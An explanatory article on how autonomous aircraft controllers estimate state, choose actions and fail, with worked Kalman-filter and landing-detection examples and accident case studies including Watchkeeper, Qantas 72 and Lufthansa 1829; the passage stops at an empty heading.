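# Autonomous aircraft control: how a controller assesses the aircraft's state, chooses actions, and fails

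## The parts of an aircraft controller and what it has to know

An aircraft flight controller is the equipment, now mostly software, that moves the control surfaces and sets the engine power so that an aircraft holds its attitude and follows a path. Lawrence Sperry demonstrated a gyroscopic autopilot to a crowd near Paris in 1914, and airliners began landing themselves in the 1960s. Pilots still chose the destination, noticed when something broke, and switched the autopilot off when it flew badly. An autonomous controller takes over some or all of those jobs. It has to work out what the aircraft is doing and what the aircraft can still do, then choose an action, possibly with nobody aboard to catch a mistake.

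### Once round the loop

A small single-engine cargo aeroplane is two kilometres from the runway, descending at 3 degrees with its flaps down. Its speed is 78 knots (40 metres per second), so it is about 105 metres up and fifty seconds from touchdown.

A probe in the airflow measures pressure, gyroscopes measure how fast the aircraft is rotating, and a satellite receiver gives a position. Engineers call these readings the measurement, written y. The controller needs the physical state, written x, which is the set of continuous quantities that describe the aircraft's motion, such as position, speed, attitude (which way the nose and wings point) and angle of attack (the angle at which the air meets the wing). Readings can be noisy or late, and on many aircraft some parts of x have no sensor. So a program called an estimator combines y with a model of how the aircraft moves to compute a best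 guess of x, called the state estimate and written x̂.

Then comes assessment: is the aircraft still on approach, is everything working, how much room is left before a limit? The decision follows a policy, a rule that maps each assessed state to an action. Out comes u, the command, which might be so many degrees of elevator (the tail surface that pitches the nose up or down) and so much throttle. Motors called actuators move the surfaces, the air pushes back, the motion changes, and the sensors read the new motion. A typical controller goes round this loop tens of times a second. In symbols:

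ẋ = f(x, u, d)

y = h(x) + n

u = π(x̂)

ẋ is the rate at which the state changes, and f is the physics that determines it, given gusts and other disturbances d. The function h describes what the sensors respond to, and n is their error. The policy π takes the estimate x̂ as input because the true state x is never available, so even a flawless policy gives a wrong command when the estimate is wrong.

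Angle of attack shows how easily that can happen. With the wings level in still air, it equals the pitch angle of the nose minus the angle of the flight path. If the example aircraft holds its nose 2 degrees above the horizon while descending along a 3-degree path, its angle of attack is 5 degrees. If it descends along a 10-degree path with the same pitch reading, its angle of attack is 12 degrees, much closer to a stall, where the wing loses lift.

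### Attitude, path and mission

Controllers rarely get from x̂ to u in one jump. Engineers usually stack slow decisions on top of fast ones.

Suppose a downdraught leaves the aircraft 10 metres below its glide slope, the sloping line it should follow to the runway. Guidance, the layer that keeps an aircraft on its path, converts the height error into a pitch angle for the nose:

θ_c = θ₀ + k_h (h_ref − h)

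The inner loop, which holds attitude, converts the pitch error into elevator:

δ = k_θ (θ_c − θ) − k_q q

Here h is the height, h_ref is the height of the approach slope at that point, θ is the pitch angle, θ₀ is its normal value on approach, and θ_c is the value guidance commands. The pitch rate is q, and δ is the elevator deflection, counted as positive when it raises the nose. The k terms are gains, which set how strongly the controller reacts. If the aircraft is 10 metres low and k_h is 0.2 degrees per metre, guidance commands 2 degrees more nose-up pitch. If k_θ is 1.5, the inner loop first applies 3 degrees of elevator. As the nose rises, the pitch error shrinks, and the k_q term opposes the rotation to prevent overshoot. These numbers are invented, but the structure is standard. Raising the nose also reduces speed, so guidance has to add power at the same time.

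Mission decisions sit above both layers, such as whether to land here, climb away and try again, or divert to another field. A controller may revisit these decisions every few minutes, or only when something changes.

The layers work together only if the inner loop settles several times faster than the path correction, because the guidance formula assumes that the nose reaches θ_c promptly. If a sluggish actuator slows the inner loop, the correction arrives late, guidance keeps commanding more nose-up, and the aircraft oscillates above and below the slope. This looks like bad guidance, even though the tail actuator is at fault.

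### More than speed and height

To choose an action, the controller needs to know the phase of flight as well as the physical state x. The phase is a discrete condition, such as climbing, approaching or landed, that determines which control logic runs. For example, the controller should cut the engine and brake just after touchdown, but doing so three metres above the ground would be disastrous, even though x may differ very little between the two moments.

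Capability is what the aircraft can still do given its faults, damage, weight and balance. If the example aircraft stalls at 60 knots with its flaps down, its approach speed of 78 knots leaves a margin of 30 percent. If the flaps jam in the up position, the wing's maximum lift coefficient (a measure of the most lift it can make at a given speed) might drop from 2.0 to 1.5. Stall speed varies with the inverse square root of that coefficient, so it would rise to about 69 knots, and the margin at 78 knots would fall to 13 percent.

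This changes the flight envelope, the set of speeds, heights, attitudes and loads within which the aircraft can fly safely. In a steady turn the wing must produce more lift than the aircraft's weight, which raises the stall speed by 19 percent at 45 degrees of bank. The stall speed is then 71 knots with working flaps and 82 knots with jammed flaps, so at 78 knots the aircraft stalls only if the flaps are jammed. A controller that compared only speed and bank with a fixed table of limits could not tell these cases apart.

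The controller also has to know about the crew and surroundings, because an unconscious pilot or a lorry on the runway changes the right action even if the aeroplane itself is unaffected. The operational state includes the crew, the surroundings and the aeroplane's physical state.

### Watchkeeper, a documented example

Manufacturers seldom publish how their controllers are designed, but crash inquiries have made public details of the one in the British Army's Watchkeeper, a reconnaissance drone with an 11-metre wingspan and a maximum mass of 500 kilograms. The Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK043) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2019), on an aircraft lost off west Wales in March 2017, describes the controller's architecture in some detail.

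The vehicle management system computer, a single box in the forward fuselage, has full authority over the flying controls. It holds all the flight control software and handles every layer of control described above. It moves the control surfaces to correct the aircraft's attitude and calculates flight paths, glide slopes and predicted landing points. It also follows a pre-programmed mission plan while responding to new commands from the ground.

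The operators sit in a container on the ground and control the aircraft only indirectly. The pilot sends an instruction such as "fly to this position and altitude" or "follow this route". A ground computer checks that each command would keep the aircraft clear of terrain, within airspace limits, and within gliding distance of an emergency recovery site. The airborne computer accepts only valid commands. If the radio link fails and does not come back, the aircraft heads for one of those sites without further instruction.

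The box contains two computers, Side A and Side B. Both receive every input and process it simultaneously, but only the active side's output, normally Side A's, reaches the rest of the aircraft. A monitoring circuit assesses both and switches to Side B when it detects a problem with Side A. If both fail, a reversionary mode tries to keep the aircraft straight and level until the system resets successfully. In this mode only the inner loop still runs, and the aircraft no longer follows its path or mission. This leaves time for a reset at altitude, but would leave much less on short approach or with a hill ahead.

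Using two computers protects well against one of them breaking, but less well against a bad input that both receive. If both apply the same logic to the same false reading, they will produce the same wrong answer, and a monitor that looks for a faulty computer will not detect a problem.

The flight control software also keeps Watchkeeper inside a preset operational envelope, with a margin against its structural and flight limits. The jammed-flap example suggests that this margin could shrink unnoticed, because a fault changes the real limits while the stored ones stay the same unless something updates them.

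Watchkeeper represents the phase of flight as a set of named modes. In "standby", the aircraft is on the ground under the control station's command. It changes to "take-off" when the crew sends the order, so it does not need sensors to detect that the flight has begun. Landing is harder because the computer must determine from measurements whether the wheels have touched down, and that judgement was involved in Watchkeeper's landing accidents.

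### Automatic, autonomous, adaptive, learned

People use these four words loosely, and the first two overlap. An automatic system follows set rules to do a set task, as an autopilot does when it holds a glide slope. An autonomous system chooses between courses of action, a choice a person would otherwise make.

Regulators define autonomy more strictly. In its March 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) reserves "autonomy" for a system that can change its own goal or intended domain of use with no outside control or oversight. It classes a system that works without human intervention under specified conditions as "advanced automation". JARUS, a group of aviation authorities that writes recommendations for drones, would also reserve the word for systems that operate entirely without human intervention. Many current drones do not meet that standard,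 according to EU Drone Port. Watchkeeper is not autonomous under EASA's definition, because it pursues goals that people gave it. However, the looser meaning is in general use, and it is more helpful for comparing controllers because it focuses on which decisions the machine makes.

The terms "adaptive" and "learned" describe how a controller gets its parameters. In the pitch example, an engineer chose the gains, and they stay fixed. An adaptive controller changes its own parameters during flight, for instance raising k_θ when the elevator seems to have become less effective. A learned controller, usually a neural network (a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers), gets its parameters from training on data or in simulation. Its makers normally freeze them before it flies, and a frozen network does not adapt. An adaptive controller doesn't have to be learned, because it can adjust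 its parameters using a formula that an engineer derived.

A controller could also continue training in the air. EASA calls this online learning, and its 2024 guidance ruled it out for the time being. In the United States, the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* treats any system that gets its capability by learning as a new kind of safety problem, even if its training ends before it flies.

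EASA sorts uses of AI into three levels, according to who decides and who acts:

- At Level 1 the AI assists a person, who takes the decisions and carries out every action.
- At Level 2 the AI may select and carry out actions itself, while a person oversees it fully and can override it at any time.
- At Level 3 the AI has full authority to decide and act, with a person monitoring remotely or with nobody involved.

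EASA (2026) also listed a Level 0 in its material for a September meeting of regulators. This level covers AI that gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision. Detailed guidance on Level 3 is still a draft, which EASA (2026) released for comment in June.

These levels grade AI, not autonomy in general, and the 2024 guidance covers only AI that learns from data. A conventionally programmed drone can therefore fly a whole mission and have no level, while a neural network that only advises a pilot has one. According to the *Automation roadmap* from SESAR JU, the European air traffic research partnership, simple tasks can reach high levels of automation without AI, but complex ones will probably need it.

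### Where autonomous controllers fly in late 2026

The most widespread example in civil flying is Garmin's Autoland, an emergency system that can take over and land an aircraft whose pilot is incapacitated. It is now on more than 2,500 aircraft and has one recorded real-world activation (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*). Its flight-critical software is very probably conventional, because Autoland was certified in May 2020, and four years later EASA still did not accept learned components at the two highest grades of software criticality.

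An aircraft can evidently manage every phase of a routine flight without a learned component. Reliable Robotics has fitted a Cessna Caravan, a single-engine cargo aircraft, with a system that handles taxi, take-off, cruise and landing while a remote pilot supervises. "We don't use AI on the airplane," its chief executive, Robert Rose, told the business aviation association NBAA. The company later demonstrated the aircraft at Albuquerque's airport in October, according to *Remotely Piloted Caravan Flies at Albuquerque Sunport* (Ryan, 2026), though the FAA did not specify whether a safety pilot was aboard.

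So it is risky to infer from a long flight with nobody touching the controls that the software learned to fly. In September, a Joby Aviation aircraft flew 3,199 miles from California to North Carolina with no control inputs from the safety pilot (AirPro News, *Joby Aviation Completes First Autonomous US Transcontinental Flight*, 2026). The same month, Popa (2026), in *A pilotless cargo aircraft flew over Louisiana*, described Elroy Air's uncrewed aircraft flying from a working airport with air traffic control. We can't tell from either flight whether the software was trained or written by hand. Both flights are also some way from routine commercial service. No electric air taxi, the type of aircraft Joby is best known for, earned FAA type certification this year, according to AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026).

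The clearest example of AI at the controls comes from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which is letting AI agents fly modified F-16s (DARPA, 2026). A human pilot sits in the cockpit and can take back control by flipping a switch.

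## Estimating speed, height and attitude from sensors

Most of the raw material for the state estimate x̂ is air pressure. A port on the side of the fuselage senses the pressure of the surrounding air, which falls by about 12 pascals for every metre of climb near sea level, and that gives height. A forward-facing tube senses the extra pressure of the oncoming air, and airspeed follows from

V = √(2Δp / ρ)

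where Δp is the extra pressure and ρ is the density of the air. At the 40 metres per second of the cargo aeroplane's approach, Δp is only about 980 pascals, or 1 percent of atmospheric pressure. It doesn't take much water in the plumbing to spoil the reading.

The controller estimates attitude by adding up the gyroscopes' rotation rates over time, which also adds up their errors. A gyroscope that reads 0.01 degrees per second too high puts the pitch angle out by 0.6 degrees after a minute. Accelerometers can correct this drift because in steady flight they show which way is down, but in a turn they also measure the acceleration of the turn. Satellite positions don't drift, but they give speed over the ground, which differs from airspeed when there is wind. The estimator has to combine these sensors because each measures something well that the others measure badly.

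### The Kalman filter

The standard way to estimate an aircraft's speed, height and attitude from its sensors is the Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. It stores a best estimate and a variance, which is the expected squared error of that estimate. It repeats two steps, predict and update.

Take height alone. The prediction step moves the old estimate forward in time:

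ĥ⁻ = ĥ + v̂ Δt

P⁻ = P + Q

Here ĥ is the last height estimate, v̂ is the vertical speed, Δt is the time since the last estimate and P is the variance. Q is the uncertainty that gusts and an imperfect model add during that time. The minus sign marks a prediction that doesn't yet include the newest reading. Suppose the cargo aeroplane's last height estimate was 302 metres, with a variance of 12 square metres, and it is descending at 2 metres per second. One second later the filter predicts 300 metres. If Q is 4, the variance grows to 16.

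Now the altimeter reads 310 metres, and its errors have a variance R of 9. The update step is:

K = P⁻ / (P⁻ + R) = 16 / 25 = 0.64

ĥ = ĥ⁻ + K (y − ĥ⁻) = 300 + 0.64 × 10 = 306.4

P = (1 − K) P⁻ = 0.36 × 16 = 5.76

The residual is the difference between the reading and the prediction, here 10 metres. The gain, K, is the fraction of the residual that the filter adds to the prediction. K is more than half because the altimeter's variance (9) is smaller than the prediction's (16). The combined estimate has a variance of 5.76, lower than either, so it should be better than the prediction or the altimeter reading alone.

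A real filter tracks a dozen or more quantities, and P becomes a matrix that also records how their errors are correlated. These correlations let the filter estimate quantities that no sensor measures. If the aircraft is higher than predicted, it has probably also been descending more slowly than estimated. If the covariance between the height and vertical-speed errors is 4, the gain for vertical speed is 4/25, or 0.16, and the same 10-metre residual raises the vertical-speed estimate by 1.6 metres per second.

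The formula for P doesn't contain the reading y, so the variance shrinks by the same amount whether the altimeter is right or wrong. Suppose a second altimeter of the same quality also reads 310 metres. The filter updates again with a gain of 0.39, giving an estimate of 307.8 metres with a variance of 3.5. This is correct if the two altimeters make independent errors. If both draw their air from one partly blocked port, the second reading adds no information. The aircraft could really be at 300 metres while the filter reports a typical error of less than 2 metres. Many filters discard readings with very large residuals, but an error that grows slowly can shift the prediction too, which keeps the residual small.

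### Voting among copies

Airliners usually carry three of each critical air-data sensor, and the flight control computers compare the readings before using any. They commonly use the median, or middle, reading. For example, angle of attack is measured by vanes, small hinged fins on the fuselage that line up with the airflow. If three vanes read 4.9, 5.1 and 12 degrees, the median is 5.1, while the mean is 7.3 because the broken vane pulls it upwards. The median stays within the range of the two good readings however badly a single vane fails.

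But suppose two of the three vanes freeze at 4.5 degrees while the true angle falls to 1.5 degrees. The median is now 4.5 degrees, and a monitor that rejects whichever vane disagrees with the other two will reject the only one still working.

How much this matters depends on whether the sensors fail independently. Suppose each vane has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a given flight. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing at least two out of three is about 3 × (10⁻⁴)², or 3 in 100 million. But suppose 5 percent of failures have a cause, such as icing, that disables all the vanes together. The chance of losing all three this way is 0.05 × 10⁻⁴, or 5 in a million, about 170 times higher. These figures are invented, but a gap like this is typical, and adding a fourth vane of the same type wouldn't close it.

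False air data also played a part in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the loss of Air France 447, though those accidents depended largely on how crew and automation shared control. The four cases below mainly concern how the false data got through.

### Qantas 72: spikes that passed a filter

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet on its way from Singapore to Perth. It had three air data inertial reference units, which process pressure, angle-of-attack and motion measurements and send the results to the flight control computers. One unit began to send intermittent false values, or spikes, for every parameter. Two minutes later, the flight control computers responded to spikes in angle of attack by pitching the aircraft down. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011), at least 110 of the 303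 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously.

The computers had a filter for this kind of fault. If one angle-of-attack value jumped away from the others, the software held the last good value for 1.2 seconds and then went back to live data. A single spike had ended by then. But if a second spike arrived 1.2 seconds after the first, just as the hold ended, the software accepted it as a real angle of attack. The false angle was high enough to look like an approaching stall, so the computers put the nose down.

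Two of the three units were working, so the faulty one was in the minority. The flaw was in the algorithm that compared them, and a fourth unit would have fed the same algorithm. The flaw was also very hard to find through flight experience, as the ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. Airbus later redesigned the algorithm.

The investigators concluded that the spikes probably occurred because the faulty unit combined the value of one parameter with the label of another. It could, for example, send out a height labelled as an angle of attack. They did not establish what triggered this.

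### Lufthansa 1829: two frozen vanes

Lufthansa 1829, an Airbus A321, left Bilbao for Munich on 5 November 2014 with 109 people aboard. Two of its three angle-of-attack vanes froze during the climb. According to the *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, the German accident investigator, vane 1 stuck at 4.2 degrees and vane 2 at 4.6 degrees about a minute later. For several minutes, the true angle stayed close enough to these values that the readings from all three vanes passed the computers' comparison.

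The A321's stall protection lowers the nose when the angle of attack exceeds a limit called AlphaProt, which falls as the Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound) rises. By the time the aircraft neared 31,000 feet, AlphaProt had fallen to 4.2 degrees, and the computers were calculating an angle of attack of about 4.5 degrees from the frozen vanes. The co-pilot, who had noticed something odd on the speed display, disconnected the autopilot, and the protection activated at once. The aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute, even with the stick as much as three-quarters of the way back. The commander took over, pulled the stick fully back and levelled off at about 27,000 feet, and nobody was hurt.

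The computers compared each vane with the average of all three and rejected any that differed from it by too much. While vanes 1 and 2 both passed, the computers used only those two. If two vanes stick at a and the third correctly reads b, the average is (2a + b)/3. The stuck vanes differ from it by a third of the gap between a and b, and the correct vane differs by two thirds, so the correct vane always reaches the threshold first. On this flight the correct vane was vane 3, and it reached the threshold about a minute after the dive began. Its rejection didn't cause the dive, because the dive had already started and the computers were already leaving vane 3 out of the calculation.

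People came close to making the same mistake. The fault message was for vane 3, and the airline's technicians, advising by text message, at first suggested switching off its data channel if necessary. The crew tried that, saw no change, and switched it back on. The technicians suspected that vanes 1 and 2 had frozen only after they looked at the readings. The crew then switched off channel 2. With vane 3 already rejected, this put the flight controls into a mode without the stall protection, and the aircraft handled normally again. By then the pilots had been holding the stick back for almost an hour. Airbus's interim procedure for other crews was to disable the protection by switching off two of the three channels.

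The BFU reported no contamination or defect that would explain the freezing. The cause was clearer in an earlier case, the 2008 crash of an A320 near Perpignan, in which the same two vanes stopped moving at altitude. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, water had entered both sensors when workers rinsed the aircraft three days before, and then it froze.

### The B-2 at Guam: a calibration that made the error

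A B-2 bomber crashed on take-off from Guam on 23 February 2008 because of moisture in three of the 24 pressure sensors in its air-data system. The US Air Force's accident investigation board found that ground crew had calibrated the system while those sensors were damp, which added a correction for the pressure error the moisture was causing. Heaters then dried the sensors before take-off, but the correction remained and made accurate readings wrong.

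The flight control computers accepted the corrected readings and calculated an airspeed that was too high and a negative angle of attack. The aircraft therefore took off at a lower speed than its displays indicated, and the computers then raised the nose to about 30 degrees to correct a nose-low condition that didn't exist. The bomber stalled and its left wing hit the ground. Both pilots ejected, and the aircraft was a total loss.

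Some maintenance crews already knew that running the heaters before calibration would drive moisture out of the sensors, but the Air Force had never added this step to the official procedure. Adding it would have been simpler than installing another set of sensors, which the same crew would presumably have calibrated on the same damp day.

### JetBlue 1230 and the Airbus recall

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark was cruising in smooth air at 35,000 feet when its nose dropped without any command from the crew. The aircraft lost about 100 feet and diverted to Tampa. Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) record reproduced by the independent site NTSB Reports (2025).

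The A320 has two elevator aileron computers, or ELACs, which control pitch and roll. In its fault report, JetBlue attributed the pitch-down to the second one. The NTSB said in an early notice that the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and that it "likely occurred during an ELAC switch change". AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes both documents. Investigators have not disclosed which value was false or how it reached the elevator, so this case is much less complete than the other three.

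On 28 November, Airbus (2025) offered the explanation that "intense solar radiation" could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. Its alert to airlines, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), specified that the weakness affected the ELAC B model when it ran software version L104. Earlier versions were not vulnerable. On the same day, EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025) ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight. The directive warned that, in the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could exceed the aircraft's structural limits.

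Airbus (2025) reported in a follow-up that about 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected and that fewer than 100 still needed work by 1 December. The fix was to restore the previous software, L103+, either by loading it or by swapping the computers, and Airbus allowed three hours of labour. In the United States the order covered 2,007 aircraft, but the FAA estimated in *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) that only about 550 might need the change.

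Radiation specialists soon disputed the solar explanation. In the University of Surrey's *Expert comment* (2025), Keith Ryden and Clive Dyer wrote that the aircraft would have met only normal radiation for its altitude on 30 October. A large solar event raised radiation at cruising height to almost ten times normal, but not until 11 November. *Struck by a cosmic ray* reported that Dyer instead suspects a cosmic ray, a particle from a distant exploding star. SIDC, Belgium's solar monitoring centre, takes the same view in *Single Event Upset*, because no burst of solar protons was in progress that day.

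Both sides accept that a particle could have flipped a bit, changing a 0 to a 1 or the reverse in a computer's memory or processor, but they disagree about where the particle came from. The evidence for the bit flip itself is indirect. According to SIDC, Airbus ran possible causes through a simulator connected to real aircraft components and ruled out everything else. This reasoning works only if the list of possible causes was complete. Three passengers have since sued JetBlue, Airbus and Thales, which makes the ELAC. They allege that JetBlue knew of a recurring glitch involving the aircraft's ELACs, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. Nobody has proved this in court, but a single particle strike would not easily explain a recurring glitch.

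Even if the bit-flip explanation is right, it is puzzling that one flipped bit caused trouble, because redundancy handles such faults well. When a particle hits one chip, the other computers still have the right answer. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, by the software engineer Dewi Daniels (2026), describes the usual defences. For example, the A380's landing-gear software keeps three copies of all critical data, one with every bit inverted, so that it can detect and restore a corrupted copy. Daniels suspects that L104 added a function that lacked this kind of protection and that the other channels did not cross-check. Daniels says this is a guess, but it would explain why reverting to the old software was enough.

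Later official documents have not settled the matter. The NTSB's investigation is still open, and its record lists the design of the ELAC software only as a possible contributing factor. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July, uses similar wording about an ELAC malfunction and doesn't mention radiation. It lets airlines fit newer approved computers instead of going back to L103+.

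### Independent faults and shared ones

As with Watchkeeper's two computers, redundancy protects against faults that strike one copy at a time. On the Lufthansa flight, the two vanes went through the same cold air and froze within about a minute of each other, and the B-2's damp sensors went through the same calibration. On Qantas 72, the fault began in a single unit, but the same algorithm judged all the copies. JetBlue 1230 may turn out to be similar. If a particle did corrupt one computer, the shared weakness was the L104 software, which thousands of aircraft were running.

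A better check is to compare a sensor with something that works on a different principle. Subtracting the flight-path angle from the pitch angle gives the angle of attack without a vane, as it did on the cargo aeroplane's approach. When the Lufthansa commander took over, the nose was 3.5 degrees below the horizon and the aircraft was descending at about 4,000 feet a minute. Its speed was roughly 220 metres per second, so its flight path was about 5.3 degrees downwards and its angle of attack was close to 2 degrees. The frozen vanes were giving 4.5 degrees. Only an updraught of about 10 metres per second could have explained the difference, and the air during the autopilot's climb had been calm enough that neither pilot reported one.

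This kind of check is coarser than a vane because ordinary gusts and turns disturb it, so it is more useful for catching bad vane readings than for replacing the vane. It also has to be independent in practice as well as in principle. On Qantas 72, the air data and the motion data from the faulty unit came through the same processor, and both contained spikes.

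## Deciding whether the aircraft is flying, landing or on the ground

A small error in the height estimate usually produces a small error in the command, and the next reading helps to correct it. An error about the phase of flight can have a much larger effect, because it makes the controller use the logic for a different phase. Just above the runway, Watchkeeper's computer makes the descent shallower to soften the landing. Once the wheels are down, it pushes the nose down so that the nosewheel can steer. A delivery drone held up by its propellers stops them after landing. Pushing the nose down and stopping the propellers are correct on the ground, but either can crash a working aircraft if it is still in the air.

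### Watchkeeper's landing states

Engineers usually represent the phases as a state machine, a program that is in exactly one named state at a time and moves to another only when a listed condition becomes true. The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016), on a crash in November 2015, gives the states and conditions for a Watchkeeper landing. In simplified form, they are:

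| State | What the aircraft does | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Standby | Flies its route towards the runway | It reaches the Connect Point, the last waypoint |
| Intercept | Corrects its height to join a 3-degree glide slope | It is close enough to the slope |
| Approach | Follows the slope down | It is 7 metres above the runway |
| Semi-flare | Halves the slope to 1.5 degrees and lines up with the runway | The computer judges that the wheels are on the ground |
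| Ground Contact | Lowers the nose and idles the engine | One second passes |
| Free Roll | Rolls along the runway | A cable across the runway stops it |

Most of these conditions depend on position, which the computer can get from several sources. The condition that ends Semi-flare is harder to test. Watchkeeper's forerunner, the Hermes 450, had a mechanical switch on its main landing gear. Some of those switches failed, and the Army wanted Watchkeeper to use rough strips that were likely to damage such a switch. Thales UK, the main contractor, therefore replaced it with a software test. Watchkeeper still has a switch on its nose gear, but the landing software doesn't use it. That switch only prevents the high-powered laser and the radar from operating on the ground.

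The software test has two stages. First, a "Ground Touch window" opens when the laser altimeters under the fuselage read less than 1 metre. The computer then looks for the jolt of a landing. When the main wheels hit the runway, the upward acceleration rises briefly, and the nose drops as the nosewheel comes down. The computer therefore calculates

G = a − q

where a is the vertical acceleration in metres per second squared, after subtracting normal gravity, and q is the pitch rate in degrees per second, which is negative when the nose is dropping. If G stays above 7 for a tenth of a second, the computer registers a touchdown. (The two quantities have different units, and the specification gives the 7 no units at all.)

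Suppose a firm landing gives a = 4 and q = −5. G is then 9, and the aircraft passes the test. But an aircraft in flight that has just pushed its nose over to descend might give a = −4 and q = −12. G is then 8, so it also passes.

After a touchdown, the computer checks for a bounce, and when the bounce ends it records that the aircraft is on the ground. If the aircraft hasn't reached Free Roll within 2.8 seconds of the window opening, the computer abandons the landing, resets its record to "in air" and climbs away.

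### How much evidence justifies stopping the motors

Watchkeeper's computer runs 20 cycles a second. The flight that ended in the 2015 crash lasted about four and three-quarter hours, or roughly 340,000 cycles, and a normal flight touches down in only one of them. Before using any evidence, a controller should therefore assign a very low probability to the aircraft having just landed. A simple example is a drone whose prior odds of having landed are one in a million.

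Each cue, such as a low height reading or a jolt, multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio:

L = P(cue | landed) / P(cue | flying)

If a cue nearly always appears after a landing and appears in flight one time in 1,000, L is about 1,000. The ratios of independent cues multiply, so n such cues give

odds = 10⁻⁶ × 1,000ⁿ

One cue raises the odds that the aircraft has landed to 1 in 1,000, two cues make them even, and three raise them to 1,000 to 1 in favour.

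Whether that is enough depends on what each mistake costs. If p is the probability that the drone has landed, stopping the motors has an expected cost of (1 − p) C_false, and leaving them running has an expected cost of p C_late. Stopping is the cheaper choice when

p / (1 − p) > C_false / C_late

Cutting the motors late wastes some battery and might let the drone scrape along the ground, but cutting them while it is still flying makes it fall. If the second mistake is 1,000 times as bad, the odds that the drone has landed must exceed 1,000 to 1 before the controller cuts the motors, so three independent cues only just reach the threshold.

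Now suppose that two of the three cues come from laser altimeters looking down through the same fog. Each gives a false low reading one time in 1,000, but when one does, so does the other half the time. The second altimeter then multiplies the odds by 2 instead of 1,000, and the total is

10⁻⁶ × 1,000 × 2 × 1,000 = 2

A controller that assumed independence would calculate odds of 1,000 to 1 and stop the motors. It would be wrong one time in three.

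The prior rises as the aircraft nears the runway. In the last metre it might be one in ten, and two independent cues would then be plenty, which is a good reason to have a Ground Touch window. But the controller should use the higher prior only if it has good evidence that the aircraft is in the last metre. Watchkeeper's evidence for this was the laser reading.

### Watchkeeper's false touchdowns

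Two Watchkeepers crashed because their computers wrongly detected a touchdown, and in both cases the crew had selected a function called master override. Normally the computer abandons a landing if, for example, the aircraft strays from the glide slope or the altimeters disagree. Master override turns off all these automatic aborts, so only the crew can abort the landing. It is meant for landings where another circuit would put people at greater risk.

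Master override can also change the touchdown test. If the computer detects a laser altimeter problem late in the approach, it stops using both lasers and opens the Ground Touch window at 20 metres instead of 1 metre, to allow for errors in the satellite height. At Watchkeeper's approach speed of about 55 knots, the last metre of descent takes between one and two seconds, and the last 20 metres take about 18. The computer therefore has more than ten times as long in which it can mistake a movement in the air for a landing, and there is no time limit to catch the mistake.

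The Army lost WK031 this way at West Wales Airport on 16 October 2014. According to FlightGlobal, the crew had taken precautions because of the weather. The computer registered a touchdown while the aircraft was still in the air, and the nose pitched down sharply 10 to 15 feet above the runway. The Defence Safety Authority later confirmed that the false touchdown had occurred in a window that opened at 20 metres.

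WK006 crashed at Boscombe Down in Wiltshire on 2 November 2015. This time the lasers were still in use when the error began. Visibility was 200 metres, with cloud below 100 feet. The ground radar that normally guides landings wasn't working, so the aircraft was using satellite positioning. Cloud was known to cause false warnings that the ground was too close. Those warnings trigger an abort, which the crew had overridden, following their procedure for low cloud.

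On each of three approaches, the computer switched on the lasers at the Connect Point, about 110 metres up. The manufacturer rates the lasers as effective to 50 metres, with a maximum range of 80, so they were very unlikely to be measuring the ground. The beams reflected off cloud just below the aircraft, both lasers read less than a metre, and the Ground Touch window opened.

On the first approach, the computer registered no touchdown within the 2.8-second limit and abandoned the landing. On the second, the aircraft was above the glide slope and pitched down to join it. This movement satisfied the touchdown test, so the computer registered a landing followed by a bounce. The time limit expired again, and the aircraft climbed away. The crew then selected master override to make sure the aircraft would land on the third approach.

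On the third approach, the lasers read 0.34 and 0.94 metres while the aircraft was at 362 feet. The aircraft pitched down, and the computer registered a touchdown and a bounce, as before, but this time the limit passed without an abort. Three and a half seconds after the window opened, the computer recorded that the aircraft was on the ground, although it was at 325 feet.

The aircraft flew normally for another 57 seconds because the landing sequence was still in Approach. At 7 metres the sequence entered Semi-flare, then left a twentieth of a second later because the condition for leaving was already true. The tail surfaces then pushed the nose down to load the nosewheel, and the aircraft hit the runway at an angle of 35 degrees.

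About 21 seconds before that final command, at 136 feet, the computer detected that the laser altimeter readings disagreed and stopped using both lasers. But it kept the on-ground record that those bad readings had made possible.

The computer had almost no evidence of a landing. Both lasers read under a metre in cloud on all three approaches, so that reading was about as likely in flight as on the ground, and its likelihood ratio was close to 1. The jolt test passed on two of the three approaches, so its ratio was perhaps 1.5. Three approaches are a tiny sample, but the two cues clearly changed the odds of a landing very little. They also tended to appear together, because the computer switched on the lasers at the point where the aircraft often had to lower its nose.

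### Software that met its specification

The WK006 inquiry compared the recorded data with the software's requirements specification and found that the conditions for each change of state had been met. The software worked as designed, but nobody intended it to declare a landing at 325 feet. The Defence Safety Authority listed flawed software logic as a cause of the crash, along with the cloud and the use of laser height at the Connect Point. It concluded that using the lasers this way in an "all weather" system was not reasonable.

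This kind of error is hard to find by testing code against its specification, because the code passes. Someone has to check whether the specification is right for an aircraft in cloud, and there was good reason to do so after WK031. Thales produced a technical note on potential modifications in June 2015, less than five months before WK006 crashed. The inquiry recommended changing the logic so that the aircraft could not register a touchdown in flight. The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016) quotes Air Marshal Dick Garwood, who headed the Defence Safety Authority, as writing that flying with the existing logic "still carries an undefined safety risk" unless someone could rule out other conditions that would cause a false touchdown.

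### WK050 and the touchdown that didn't register

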